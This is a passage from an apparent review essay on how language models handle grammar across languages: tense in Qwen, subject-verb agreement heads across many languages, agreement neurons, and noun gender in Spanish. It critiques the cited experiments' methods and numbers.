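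Removing the past-tense heads has a quite different effect. The correct form hardly moves, while present-tense forms rise, and in the example that Zhang and colleagues show, a present-tense verb becomes the second most probable token. They conclude that these heads suppress present-tense rivals. An invented example shows why the ranking can help to separate this from simply promoting the past. Suppose *visited* has a logit of 10, *visit* has 6 and an unrelated word, *went*, has 8:

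| | *visited* | *visit* | *went* |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the heads | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Without them, if they had added 3 to *visited* | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Without them, if they had taken 3 from *visit* | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The gap between the two forms of *visit* shrinks from 4 to 1 in both cases. But if the heads promote *visited*, removing them would drop it below *went*, whereas if they suppress *visit*, removing them would raise *visit* above *went*. The results in Qwen look more like suppression. Unrelated past-tense verbs do fall slightly, so the heads probably also promote past forms a little. Checking the lowest-scoring tokens in the heads' output would test this more directly, because a head that suppresses present-tense forms should give them negative scores. Zhang and colleagues list only the highest-scoring tokens.

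The paper also calls the past-tense heads "crucial for task completion" in English, which is a stronger claim than its results support. It reports neither accuracy nor the zero-rank rate after removing these heads. A present-tense form in second place still ranks below the past form, so accuracy may have changed very little. The appendix states that past-tense verbs move up in rank when the heads are removed, while the main text states that the correct form's rank barely changes. In either case, the model doesn't need these two heads to rank the correct form highly.

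### Removing the late feed-forward layers

If the past-tense heads mainly suppress competing tokens, some other component has to produce *visited*. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in the last feed-forward layers because of earlier work on English. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied how GPT2-Medium turns a verb into its past form. They decoded the residual stream into vocabulary at each layer and found that the verb the model was given becomes the top prediction first. A late feed-forward network then adds a vector to the stream, and the past form replaces it as the top prediction.

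The same happens with facts such as capital cities. If $h$ is a state that reads as *Poland* and $o$ is the vector the feed-forward network adds, then $h + o$ reads as *Warsaw*. In this account, the attention heads bring the right word to the right position, and the feed-forward layers turn it into the word the task requires.

Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward networks in Qwen's last four layers and repeated the tense task:

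| Measure | Intact | Without the late feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| English accuracy | 97.44% | 47.44% |
| English zero-rank rate | 58.06% | 17.74% |
| Chinese zero-rank rate | 25.08% | 24.19% |

The English accuracy is close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing between the two forms. A model that merely repeated the verb in the prompt would score near zero, because it would rank *visit* higher almost every time. Some other part of Qwen must still make the past form more likely, and the past-tense heads are the obvious candidates.

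The paper's example uses the verb *visit*. Without the late layers, *visited* drops one place in the model's predictions, while *visit*, *visits* and two Chinese words for "visit" (参观 and 访问) move towards the top. The model still predicts the right verb but no longer favours the right form, as expected when a grammar-specific component is removed. Because Chinese words appear in the predictions for an English sentence, the copy heads probably pass on a meaning that either language could express, and the late layers may help to select the English word as well as its tense.

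Zhang and colleagues assume that the late feed-forward layers "remain unactivated" in the Chinese task. They did not measure the layers' activity, and feed-forward layers process every token regardless of language. Their ablation supports the narrower claim that the Chinese answer does not depend on these layers.

It also doesn't show which of the four layers contribute to the inflection. In each layer of Qwen, attention comes before the feed-forward network, so the network in layer 20 has already run when the copy heads in layer 21 supply the verb. Only the last three networks can change what the copy heads add. Removing the networks one at a time would show whether the one in layer 20 contributes to the inflection.

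Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The task description gives Qwen's accuracy in English as 96.77 per cent, or 60 of the 62 verbs, but the ablation starts from 97.44 per cent. No whole number of verbs out of 62 gives 97.44 or 47.44 per cent, but 76 and 37 out of 78 do, so the accuracy figures may come from a larger set of verbs. The Chinese zero-rank rate before ablation is variously given as 25.81, 25.9 and 25.08 per cent. The first matches 16 out of 62, and the last is probably a slip. The text also refers to layers 20 to 24, while the accompanying figure shows layers 20 to 23. The figure must be right, because Qwen's 24 layers are numbered 0 to 23.

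These errors hardly affect the contrast between the languages. The number of verbs for which Qwen ranks the right form first falls from 36 to 11 in English, but only from 16 to 15 in Chinese.

### Inflecting or copying

The two tasks also differ in whether the prompt contains the answer. The English prompt contains *visit* but not *visited*, so the model has to produce the past-tense form, whereas the Chinese prompt contains the exact word the model has to repeat. The late feed-forward layers could therefore be necessary for producing any word that the prompt does not contain, rather than for English or tense specifically.

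Experiments by Merullo and colleagues, who also removed late feed-forward layers, make this a serious alternative. Without those layers, the model could no longer do tasks that required it to transform a word in the prompt, but its performance fell little on tasks whose answer was already in the prompt. The questions were about colours and capital cities, and involved no verbs or second language. If Qwen works the same way, it would produce the contrast that Zhang and colleagues found even if none of its parts specialised in English or in inflection.

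Part of their conclusion survives this objection. English grammar does create an extra step that Chinese grammar does not, and Qwen seems to carry out that step in its late feed-forward layers. What remains open is whether those layers contain parts that serve inflection in particular, or whether English inflection is one of many tasks for the same general machinery. A few further ablations could help to decide. The table gives the result that each explanation predicts after removing the late layers:

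| Task | Layers needed for all English output | Layers needed only for inflection | Layers needed for any answer not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: "Now I visit. Yesterday I also" (*visited*) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| English: "Yesterday I visited. Last week I also" (*visited*) | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| English: the opposite of *hot* | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Chinese: the opposite of 热 ("hot") | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

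Zhang and colleagues ran only the task in the first row, for which all three explanations predict the same result. Their Chinese task rules out the idea that the model needs these layers for everything it writes, but it does not show which of the three explanations is right. The findings on capital cities favour the explanation in the last column, at least for whole layers in GPT-2. Some of the thousands of neurons in each layer could still specialise in the past tense, but removing four entire layers is too coarse a test to find them.

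English verbs such as *cut*, *put* and *hit* closely match the Chinese sentences because their present and past forms are the same. In "Now I cut. Yesterday I also cut", the sentence is about the past and the language is English, but the model can copy the answer. The researchers kept only regular verbs, which excluded these. The template that ends in the present would also be informative, because the model has to turn *visited* back into *visit*. If removing the late layers harmed that task too, the layers would be changing verb forms in general, not just producing the past tense.

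Another weakness is that Qwen ranked the right verb first for only 16 of the 62 verbs in Chinese, and the zero-rank rate does not measure changes in the other 46. The ablation could have pushed the correct answer from second place to five-hundredth for all 46 without changing the score. Average changes in rank, which Zhang and colleagues report for the heads, would have revealed this. The 16 successes may also be the verbs that are easiest for the model to copy. Even so, a low starting point alone cannot explain the difference between the languages. English lost about 70 per cent of its correct first choices, and a similar loss in Chinese would have left about five verbs instead of the 15 that remained.

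Zhang and colleagues also do not report removing four feed-forward networks from elsewhere in the model, so some of the damage in English could come from any disturbance to the final layers. The Chinese result partly controls for such general damage, but the damage may affect copying a word less than choosing between two forms of the same verb, which have similar meanings and spellings.

### The Chinese marker for completed events

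The past-tense heads are also less exclusive to English than their activation frequency suggests. They promote some Chinese verbs with the suffix 了, such as 进行了 ("carried out"), and Zhang and colleagues note that the heads still represent the past strongly when the input is Chinese. A head with low activation frequency can still have a function in Chinese, because low frequency means only that its contribution seldom exceeds the threshold on these sentences.

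According to *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025), the suffix marks an event as complete relative to some point in the past, present or future, and adverbs or context supply the time. It is therefore not a past tense, but completed events are mostly past events. *SLING* (2022), a test of language models' knowledge of Chinese grammar, relies on this connection. A sentence with 了 about establishing a policy is acceptable with "last year" and unacceptable with "next year". According to *SLING*, the suffix can appear in a sentence about the future only with both a future-oriented adverb and another particle. It would therefore make sense for a head that represents "this event is over" to promote *visited* in English and 参观了 in Chinese.

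The Chinese template is poorly suited to detecting such a role because it tests the model's prediction of the bare verb, and 了 comes after the verb. A speaker describing yesterday's visit might say 昨天我也参观了. With the tokenisation that the experiment assumes, the choice between 了 and the full stop would come one token later. Comparing that choice after "昨天我也参观" ("yesterday I also visit") and after "现在我也参观" ("now I also visit") would provide something close to the minimal pair that Chinese otherwise lacks. If zeroing heads 19.4 and 19.5 made 了 less likely in the "yesterday" sentence, the heads would have a grammatical role in both languages.

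The suffix 了 may also explain some of Qwen's failures in Chinese. The promoted tokens include 进行了, which indicates that Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some combinations of a verb and 了. If a tested verb has such a token, Qwen may rank it above the bare verb, and the zero-rank rate would count this as an error even though the combination is good Chinese.

### Related findings in other models and languages

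No one seems to have directly replicated the past-tense circuit in another model or pair of languages, but several studies are relevant to parts of it. One of the main tasks in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) is converting present-tense verbs to the past. The researchers showed models examples of a task, combined the outputs of a few attention heads into one vector, and added this vector to the model's state on new prompts. Averaged over six tasks, this improved performance both when the prompt contained no examples and when its examples had shuffled answers.

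Attention heads can evidently signal to later layers that a verb should be in the past tense, and those layers then produce the past form. Heads 19.4 and 19.5 in Qwen are well placed to do this, directly before the late feed-forward layers. However, removing them barely changed the rank of the correct past form, so other heads probably supply the same signal. Removing the two heads together with other candidates would test this.

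Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025), in *TenseLoC*, looked for tense in Llama 3.1 8B using English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. They added random noise to the token embeddings that carry tense, which makes the correct verb less likely. They then restored the original activations in one layer $\ell$ and one type of component $S$ at a time, and measured how much of the verb's probability came back:

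$$\Delta p^{\ell,S} = p^{\ell,S}_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupt}}$$

Across the languages, restoring the output of the attention heads around layer 16, halfway through the model, had a clear effect, and restoring the feed-forward activations had a smaller one. This seems to conflict with the results in Qwen, where the late feed-forward layers mattered a lot for English.

The prompts probably explain the difference. Each contained a complete sentence, such as "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple", followed by the same sentence cut off before *ate*. The model could copy the answer, just as Qwen could in Chinese, so the findings of Merullo and colleagues would lead us to expect a smaller role for the feed-forward layers. If the noise fell on the verb in the complete sentence, it also hid which verb to repeat, and restoring the activations would bring back the word along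 with its tense. The result for Thai, whose verbs do not inflect, also reveals little about inflection, because repeating a word does not require inflection in any language.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also tried to control tense with sparse autoencoder features. They chose features that respond to English tense and strengthened or weakened them while Llama answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether "barks", "barked" or "will bark" fits a sentence beginning with "Yesterday". The best settings raised accuracy in English from 81 to 84 per cent for the past, from 39 to 50 for the present and from 76 to 85 for the future.

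They report that the features for the past and present also work in German. For the German present, doubling the features' strength in layer 16 raised accuracy from 60 to 71 per cent, but reducing them to a tenth of their strength raised it to 72 per cent. Weakening a feature for the present tense should have made the model choose the present less often, so the improvement is poor evidence that these features represent the present tense in German. The test also did not require the model to produce a verb form, only to answer A, B or C.

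*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) gives better evidence of sharing. The researchers had a model translate between English, French and German, and changed a single feature that the model uses for tense in all three. This could switch the tense of the verb the model was about to write in each language. All three languages mark tense on the verb, so the experiment does not show what the feature would do in a language that does not, such as Chinese.

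Qwen's past-tense heads may also serve other languages with past-tense forms. Similarly, Gidi and colleagues compared 29 languages and found that heads for verb agreement were partly shared. Zhang and colleagues tested only one language with past-tense forms, so they could not distinguish heads for English from heads for the past tense. A Spanish version of their template, "Ahora visito. Ayer también", calls for *visité* ("I visited"). If zeroing heads 19.4 and 19.5 made *visito* ("I visit") rise in the ranking, as *visit* does in English, the heads would be specific to a grammatical category and not to a language. Spanish endings also mark the subject's person, which could complicate the result. Swedish would avoid that problem because each verb has the same past form for every subject.

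## Verb agreement in languages that mark it and languages that do not

To distinguish a component for English from a component for inflection, researchers need several languages that inflect their verbs and several that do not. In August 2026, Gidi and colleagues made this comparison for verb agreement, using 24 languages with overt agreement, four without it (Chinese and three Scandinavian languages), and English, which falls in between. They identified the attention heads that affect the choice of verb form in each language, then measured how much these heads overlap across languages.

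### Conjugation prompts and filters

Each prompt names a verb and a pronoun. The English version is "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", which the model should continue with *speaks*. The researchers translated this template into every language and created minimal pairs by changing only the pronoun. They used four pairs of subjects:

| Subjects | Spanish | English | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
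| I / you (singular) | hablo / hablas | speak / speak | talar / talar |
| I / he | hablo / habla | speak / speaks | talar / talar |
| we / they | hablamos / hablan | speak / speak | talar / talar |
| he / they | habla / hablan | speaks / speak | talar / talar |

The fixed template keeps corresponding words in the same positions, which patching requires, but it looks more like a grammar book than ordinary text. Some of the heads that matter with this template may help the model recite conjugation tables and matter less when it writes a story.

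In languages that mark agreement, the researchers kept only verbs whose two forms differ only in the last token. Spanish *esconder* ("to hide") qualifies because the tokeniser splits its forms into *es-con-do* and *es-con-des*, but *conocer* ("to know") does not, because its forms become *con-oz-co* and *con-oces*. This filter reduces the choice between forms to a single prediction, but it removes many verbs whose stem changes with the subject.

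They also dropped every prompt for which the model produced the wrong form. The results therefore describe only how models conjugate verbs correctly, and cannot show whether errors arise when these heads fail to contribute. They analyzed a language in a given model only if at least 50 prompts passed both filters. Five of the original 34 languages, including Irish and Persian, did not meet this requirement in any model.

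The six models, from five families, are BLOOM 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. For each pair of subjects, Gidi and colleagues took 50 prompts and patched one head at a time, in both directions. They call the prompt with the intended subject "clean" and the other "corrupted", although both are grammatical. They copied each head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run and checked whether the model moved towards the clean prompt's verb form.

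### Two measures of recovery

Target-logit recovery is the average rise in the logit of the clean prompt's verb form. If $L[y]$ is the logit of token $y$, then for head $h$ and $n$ prompts

$$M_{\text{target}}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L^{(i)}_{\text{patched}}[y^{(i)}_{\text{clean}}] - L^{(i)}_{\text{corrupted}}[y^{(i)}_{\text{clean}}]\right)$$

Minimal-pair recovery uses the contrast between the two competing forms, $\Delta = L[y_{\text{clean}}] - L[y_{\text{corrupted}}]$, averaged over the prompts. It is the share of the lost contrast that patching restores:

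$$M_{\text{pair}}(h) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Suppose the clean subject is *tú* ("you"), which requires *comes* ("eat"), and the corrupted subject is *yo* ("I"), which requires *como*. With invented logits, two heads might give these results:

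| Run | *comes* | *como* | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (*tú*) | 14 | 10 | +4 |
| Corrupted (*yo*) | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Corrupted, with head A patched | 12 | 11 | +1 |
| Corrupted, with head B patched | 12 | 14 | −2 |

Patching head A moves the contrast from −2 to +1. This is three of the six points between the corrupted and clean runs, so head A's minimal-pair recovery is 0.5. Head B raises both forms equally, so its minimal-pair recovery is 0. Yet both heads have a target-logit recovery of 2, because each raises *comes* from 10 to 12. Target-logit recovery can therefore be high even for a head that promotes the verb without affecting its ending.

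Only target-logit recovery works for languages without overt agreement. In Swedish, *talar* is correct for both subjects, so the contrast subtracts the logit of *talar* from itself and is zero in every run. The logit of *talar* can still change when the subject does, and target-logit recovery measures how much of that change passes through a head. A positive value in Swedish therefore does not show that the head is involved in agreement.

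The scores of all the heads in a model form a map for each language. Gidi and colleagues took the absolute value of every score and calculated the correlation between two languages' maps, keeping the model, pair of subjects and patching direction the same. A high correlation means that the same heads have large effects in both languages. Because absolute values have no sign, a head that promotes the correct form in Spanish and suppresses it in Finnish would count as a match.

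### Heads that languages with agreement share

Among languages with overt agreement, the maps based on minimal-pair recovery had an average correlation of 0.59. The table gives the averages for each pair of subjects:

| Subjects | Does English mark the difference? | Restoring the form for the first | Restoring the form for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| I / you (singular) | No | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| I / he | Yes | 0.64 | 0.60 |
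| we / they | No | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| he / they | Yes | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The overlap is substantial but far from complete, and it varies a good deal (standard deviation 0.32). It extends beyond a few closely related languages, although 20 of the 24 are Indo-European (the others are Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish). Neither a model's size nor its accuracy in a language consistently predicts the correlations, and training models to follow instructions changes them little. In a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, the correlations tended to rise between the 1,000th and the 300,000th training step, so the languages come to share heads gradually.

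With target-logit recovery, the correlations among the same languages are lower and more variable. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share heads most strongly for choosing the ending and rely more on language-specific computation for predicting the verb form as a whole. Another difference between the measures could also contribute to the change in correlations. If patching adds the same amount to every token's logit, target-logit recovery changes even though the probabilities do not, while minimal-pair recovery stays the same.

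### Across the divide, with English in between

Comparisons between languages with and without overt agreement have to use target-logit recovery. By that measure, the maps of two languages with agreement are much more similar than those of a language with agreement and one without, and this gap appears in every model family. The maps of languages without agreement are not very similar to each other either, so these languages do not seem to share an alternative set of heads.

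Part of this result may have a simpler explanation. Since *talar* is right for every subject, changing *jag* ("I") to *du* ("you") may barely change its logit. The effects in the Swedish map would then be small and partly random, so the map would correlate weakly with any other. Comparing two Swedish maps made from separate sets of 50 prompts would test this. If they did not resemble each other, the low correlation with Spanish would be weak evidence of which heads the model uses for Swedish.

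Ancestry is a less likely explanation, because Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are in a different group from their close relative Icelandic, which has overt agreement. The group averages combine the three Scandinavian languages with Chinese, so comparing Icelandic and Swedish separately with a distant language such as Turkish would give a clearer answer.

English provides the best evidence because it allows a comparison within one language. Gidi and colleagues compared English with the 24 languages on pairs of subjects where English changes the verb (I / he and he / they) and pairs where it does not (I / you and we / they). In all six models, the English maps were more similar to the other languages' maps for the pairs where English changes the verb. This difference was largest in Gemma 2 and BLOOM and smallest in Mistral and Llama 2.

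A component that only detects English text can't explain this shift, since every prompt in the comparison is in English. The choice of subjects doesn't seem to explain it either. Among the 24 languages, the average correlation in the table above is 0.59 both for the two pairs that English marks and for the two that it doesn't. This check is only approximate, because these averages use minimal-pair recovery and the English comparison uses target-logit recovery.

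In Qwen's past-tense circuit, English seemed to require parts that Chinese did not. For agreement, the use of additional parts evidently depends on the grammatical operation rather than the language, since English behaves like languages with overt agreement when its verb needs *-s*. An attention head specific to that operation can therefore have different effects on two sentences in the same language.

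The objection about weak effects still applies to the English result. "I speak" and "you speak" have the same verb form, so patching has little to restore, just as in Swedish. The experiment shows that the shared heads affect the verb when its ending depends on the subject, but it does not show that they are inactive otherwise. Swedish does mark the subject's person in reflexive pronouns, as in *jag tvättar mig* ("I wash myself") and *du tvättar dig* ("you wash yourself"). Patching the shared heads just before *mig* or *dig* would show whether they carry the subject's person in Swedish too, even though the verb form does not depend on it.

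### Attention to the pronoun

Gidi and colleagues also took the 20 heads with the largest effects in each condition and measured where their attention went when the model was about to predict the ending. The paper gives the shares for the pronoun and for the rest of the prompt, which leave the remainder for the infinitive:

| Languages | Measure used to select the heads | Pronoun | Infinitive | Rest of the prompt |
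|---|---|---|---|---|
| With overt agreement | Minimal-pair recovery | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.689 |
| With overt agreement | Target-logit recovery | 0.291 | 0.024 | 0.685 |
| Without overt agreement | Target-logit recovery | 0.177 | 0.061 | 0.762 |

Heads selected in languages with agreement give the pronoun about 0.29 of their attention, compared with 0.18 in languages without it, as expected if the heads fetch the subject's person and number. In languages without agreement, the infinitive gets more than twice as much attention, which makes sense because the verb form depends on the verb alone. But most of the attention in every group goes to the rest of the prompt, and a head's attention to a word doesn't show what information the head takes from that word.

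The researchers also examined heads that ranked among the top 20 in two languages, and compared how each head divided its attention in the two. The average similarity was about 0.93, which they take as evidence that the heads do similar work in both languages. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. The average profiles in the last two rows of the table, which supposedly reflect different behaviour, have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and a correlation of 0.97. These numbers are not strictly comparable with the 0.93, because averages are smoother than the profiles of single heads. But with only three categories and most of the attention in one of them, almost any two profiles will look alike.

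### Earlier work on agreement across languages

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) made the first causal comparison of agreement units in multilingual transformers and found much less sharing. They studied English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, all of which mark agreement. They used a small version of XGLM, which predicts the next word, and multilingual BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides.

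One of their sentences begins "The doctor near the cars" and continues with *observes* or *observe*. They calculated the ratio $y$ of the wrong form's probability to the right one's. They then gave a single unit $z$ the activation it would have had if the sentence had begun "The doctors near the cars", and measured the relative change in the ratio:

$$y = \frac{P(\textit{observe})}{P(\textit{observes})}, \qquad \mathrm{NIE}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_z - y}{y}\right]$$

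The result is the unit's "natural indirect effect". For instance, if the ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the effect is 0.5, and the unit carries some information about the subject's number.

The units that Mueller and colleagues call neurons are evidently entries in the residual stream, not hidden units of a feed-forward network. XGLM has 25,600 of them, which equals 1,024 entries for the model's state before the first layer and 1,024 more after each of its 24 layers. Searching among these units therefore locates information in the residual stream, but not the component that put it there.

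The researchers compared the 30 units with the largest effects for each language and sentence type. In XGLM, the overlap between languages was significantly greater than chance, but much smaller than the overlap between sentence types within one language. Most of the top units were specific to one language. In multilingual BERT, languages rarely shared more units than expected by chance.

Even a couple of shared units is statistically significant here, because two random sets of 30 units from 25,600 would have only 0.035 units in common on average. The overlap was greatest for English and French, which share a lot of vocabulary, and some of it may come from the words rather than the grammar. When the researchers replaced the nouns and verbs in the English sentences with shorter ones, some of the top units changed even though the grammar stayed the same.

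The layers where the units had their effects were more alike than the units themselves. The layer patterns were similar across languages in the multilingual models but differed more between models trained on a single language. They also depended on whether other words separated the subject from the verb. Gidi and colleagues' prompts always place the pronoun right before the verb, so their results may not extend to sentences like the one about the doctor near the cars.

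The studies differ too much for their results to conflict directly. An attention head can write to many entries of the residual stream, so two languages may use the same head even if the 30 entries with the largest effects differ. The correlation between maps covers every head, whereas the list of 30 entries leaves out the rest. XGLM, with 564 million parameters, is also much smaller than the models in the later study.

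Two circuits can also have low overlap even when they do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five English-language models for the circuit that copies a repeated sequence, using common words in some searches and rare words in others. The circuits had different connections, but each also worked on the other kinds of words. Even repeated searches with equally common words produced different circuits. A smaller test on verb agreement gave the same pattern. Low similarity between the Swedish and Spanish maps is therefore not enough to show that the model processes the two languages differently.

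### A number signal that works in English and Spanish

Similar locations do not prove that heads perform the same computation either. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, tested more directly whether they do in Gemma 2B. They used English sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb, and similar sentences in Spanish. In the English sentences, "executive" requires *has* and "executives" requires *have*.

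Activation patching pointed to the same attention head, 13.7, in both languages. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects separate along the first principal component, the direction in which the outputs vary most. When the researchers added a multiple of the direction found in English to the head's output in Spanish sentences with a singular subject, the model preferred the plural verb. Subtracting it in sentences with a plural subject made the model prefer the singular verb.

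In one Spanish example, the ten most probable words originally included *era* ("was"), *es* ("is") and *fue* ("was"). After the intervention they included *son* ("are") and *eran* ("were") instead, while common words such as *de* and *en* stayed near the top. The intervention changed the verb's number without making the model switch to English. A component that signalled the language could not have had this effect. The experiment also shows that the same signal has the same meaning in both languages, which a comparison of maps does not show. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar transfer of number between more languages, but had to leave out Chinese because it lacks grammatical number.

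Ferrando and Costa-jussà also examined the feed-forward layers, which Gidi and colleagues did not. In layer 13, most of the feed-forward network's contribution to the choice between verb forms in English comes from a single neuron, number 2069. Gemma's neurons are gated, like Llama's, so their activations can be positive or negative. This neuron's activation is positive when the subject is plural, which promotes *are* and *were*, and negative when the subject is singular, which promotes *is*, *has* and *was*.

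Another neuron, number 1138 in layer 17, activates only when the subject is plural. The tokens it promotes most are plural verb forms in languages other than English, such as French *ont* ("have"), Italian *avevano* ("had") and Spanish *constituyen* ("constitute"). It is one of the best candidates for a component specific to both grammar and a group of languages. The head seems to supply the subject's number for both English and Spanish, and later neurons such as this one may turn it into the verb forms of particular languages.

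The evidence for that division of labour is incomplete. It comes from the neuron's weights and the vocabulary it promotes. The researchers did not switch the neuron off to test whether doing so would impair agreement in Spanish or Italian but not in English. The layer as a whole does contribute more to the choice of verb form in Spanish than in English, which is consistent with that division.

Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have a head with a similar role. In Gemma 2 2B, the intervention fully reversed the Spanish preference only for plural subjects. Ferrando and Costa-jussà caution that their results cover one model family and two languages, both of which distinguish singular and plural verbs in the forms they tested. The results therefore cannot show what the signal does in a language like Swedish.

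### Whether different types of agreement share units

A component could serve agreement in general instead of only agreement between subject and verb. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested this in December 2025 with seven models and 67 types of grammatical contrast in English. Each type has 1,000 pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. The contrasts include three types of agreement:

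| Type | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb | The dog barks | The dog bark |
| Determiner and noun | these books | these book |
| Pronoun and the noun it refers to | Mary saw herself | Mary saw himself |

Like Mueller and colleagues, the researchers searched the residual stream. For each contrast, they recorded every unit's activation at the last token of each sentence and selected the 1 per cent of units whose activations were most reliably larger in one set of sentences than in the other. Repeating the selection using each half of the 1,000 pairs gave largely the same units, with an overlap of 63 to 95 per cent.

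Contrasts that test different types of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent of their units, while an agreement contrast and one unrelated to agreement shared 6 to 8 per cent. Random sets of this size would share 1 per cent. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models, but that several other categories linguists use, such as quantifiers, do not have a common set of units.

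Some of the shared units may respond to unexpected words rather than to grammar. As a control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to these substitutions overlapped by 13 per cent with the agreement units. This is only slightly below the lowest overlap between agreement types, and above every figure for grammatical contrasts unrelated to agreement.

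Zeroing the units selected for a contrast lowered the models' accuracy on new sentences of the same type by 7.6 percentage points on average, while zeroing random units lowered it by 1.7. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma 3 4B. These figures cover all 67 contrasts and show that the selected units matter for their own contrast. To show that different types of agreement depend on common units, the researchers would have to zero the units selected for subject-verb agreement, for example, and test whether accuracy also falls on pairs like "these books" and "these book".

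They also found that in Gemma 3, agreement contrasts in English and Russian shared 10 per cent of their units, while those in English and Chinese shared 2.2 per cent, not far above chance. The Chinese contrasts tested pronouns and classifiers (words that stand between a number and a noun and depend on the kind of noun), not verb endings. The low overlap fits the view that models share units when languages perform the same operation, but differences in script, vocabulary and word order could also explain it.

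A larger study compares only languages that mark agreement in number between subject and verb. The overlap between the units selected for this agreement ranges from 72 per cent for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for Tamil and Breton, so languages that mark the same agreement evidently need not share units. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, the overlap tends to be greater between those with similar syntax. The model may handle some languages poorly, in which case the units selected for them would be partly random and the overlap would underestimate what they share.

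## Grammatical gender and other categories that English lacks

English marks tense on its verbs and has a little agreement, so a model trained mostly on English text needs some components for both. Grammatical gender is a stricter test of whether models develop components for grammar that English lacks. In French, a singular article or an adjective used with *table* must be feminine, while English articles and adjectives don't change with gender.

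English has other kinds of gender. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in language models, distinguishes lexical gender, which is part of a noun's meaning (*woman* goes with *she*), from social gender, which reflects a stereotype (*nurse* with *she*, *pilot* with *he*). Both concern people and can affect which pronoun a model writes, whereas grammatical gender applies to every noun, including nouns for objects and ideas. In a French word such as *actrice* ("actress"), the grammatical gender matches the person's gender, so it is hard to separate the two in an experiment limited to nouns for people.

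### What a gender circuit has to do

In "la table est verte" ("the table is green"), attention heads would have to carry the stored gender of *table* to the adjective's position, where later feed-forward layers could select *verte* over *vert*.

The article complicates this because it comes before the noun. A model that writes from left to right chooses *la* before *table*, and the article then limits which nouns can follow. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, had this problem with German articles. For models that read only from left to right, they added a classifier that also uses the words after the article.

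After "la table est", an attention head could also copy the feminine gender from the article *la* without using anything the model has stored about *table*. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), which studies a small purpose-built model of gender in Occitan, illustrates how useful articles are. The model's attention falls mostly on the noun and then typically on its article, and no attention head specialises in one part of speech. To prevent this copying, an experiment could use French nouns whose article shortens to *l'*. In "l'arbre est vert" ("the tree is green") and "l'herbe est verte" ("the grass is green"), only the noun can determine the adjective's form.

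### Changing the gender of Spanish nouns

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) tested how a noun's gender affects a model's internal states. Ordinary sentences with masculine nouns tend to differ in topic from those with feminine nouns. To isolate gender, the researchers wrote a program that takes real Spanish sentences and changes the gender of one noun and of every word that agrees with it. "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("the talented programmer wrote the code") becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The second *el* stays the same because it belongs to *código*.

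Some of the new sentences are odd, such as one in which a man gives birth to six babies, but their oddness helps separate gender from the contexts that usually accompany it. A native speaker who checked a sample judged 76 per cent of the program's gender changes correct.

For each of $N$ pairs, Amini and colleagues subtracted the noun's state in the feminine sentence from its state in the masculine one, then averaged the differences:

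$$\psi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i^{\text{masc}} - r_i^{\text{fem}}\right)$$

They did the same for adjectives and determiners (mostly articles). In multilingual BERT, the average effect on nouns was close in direction to the effect on adjectives (cosine similarity 0.86) but less close to the effect on determiners (0.58). Gender evidently does not change every agreeing word's state in the same way.

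In BERT and XLM-R, another multilingual model that predicts hidden words, a single direction accounted for nearly 20 per cent of the variation between the paired nouns. In a Spanish version of GPT-2, one or two directions accounted for more than half. Even in BERT and XLM-R, a noun's position along the main direction was largely enough to separate masculine nouns from feminine ones.

The researchers then tested whether this average effect could change XLM-R's predictions. They hid a word, added the average effect to the model's state at that position (or subtracted it), and compared the resulting predictions with those for the sentence of the other gender. Lower numbers mean a closer match:

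| Hidden word | State unchanged | Average effect from pairs | Average effect from unpaired sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 4.85 | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| Adjective | 2.29 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Noun | 3.75 | 1.53 | 1.74 |

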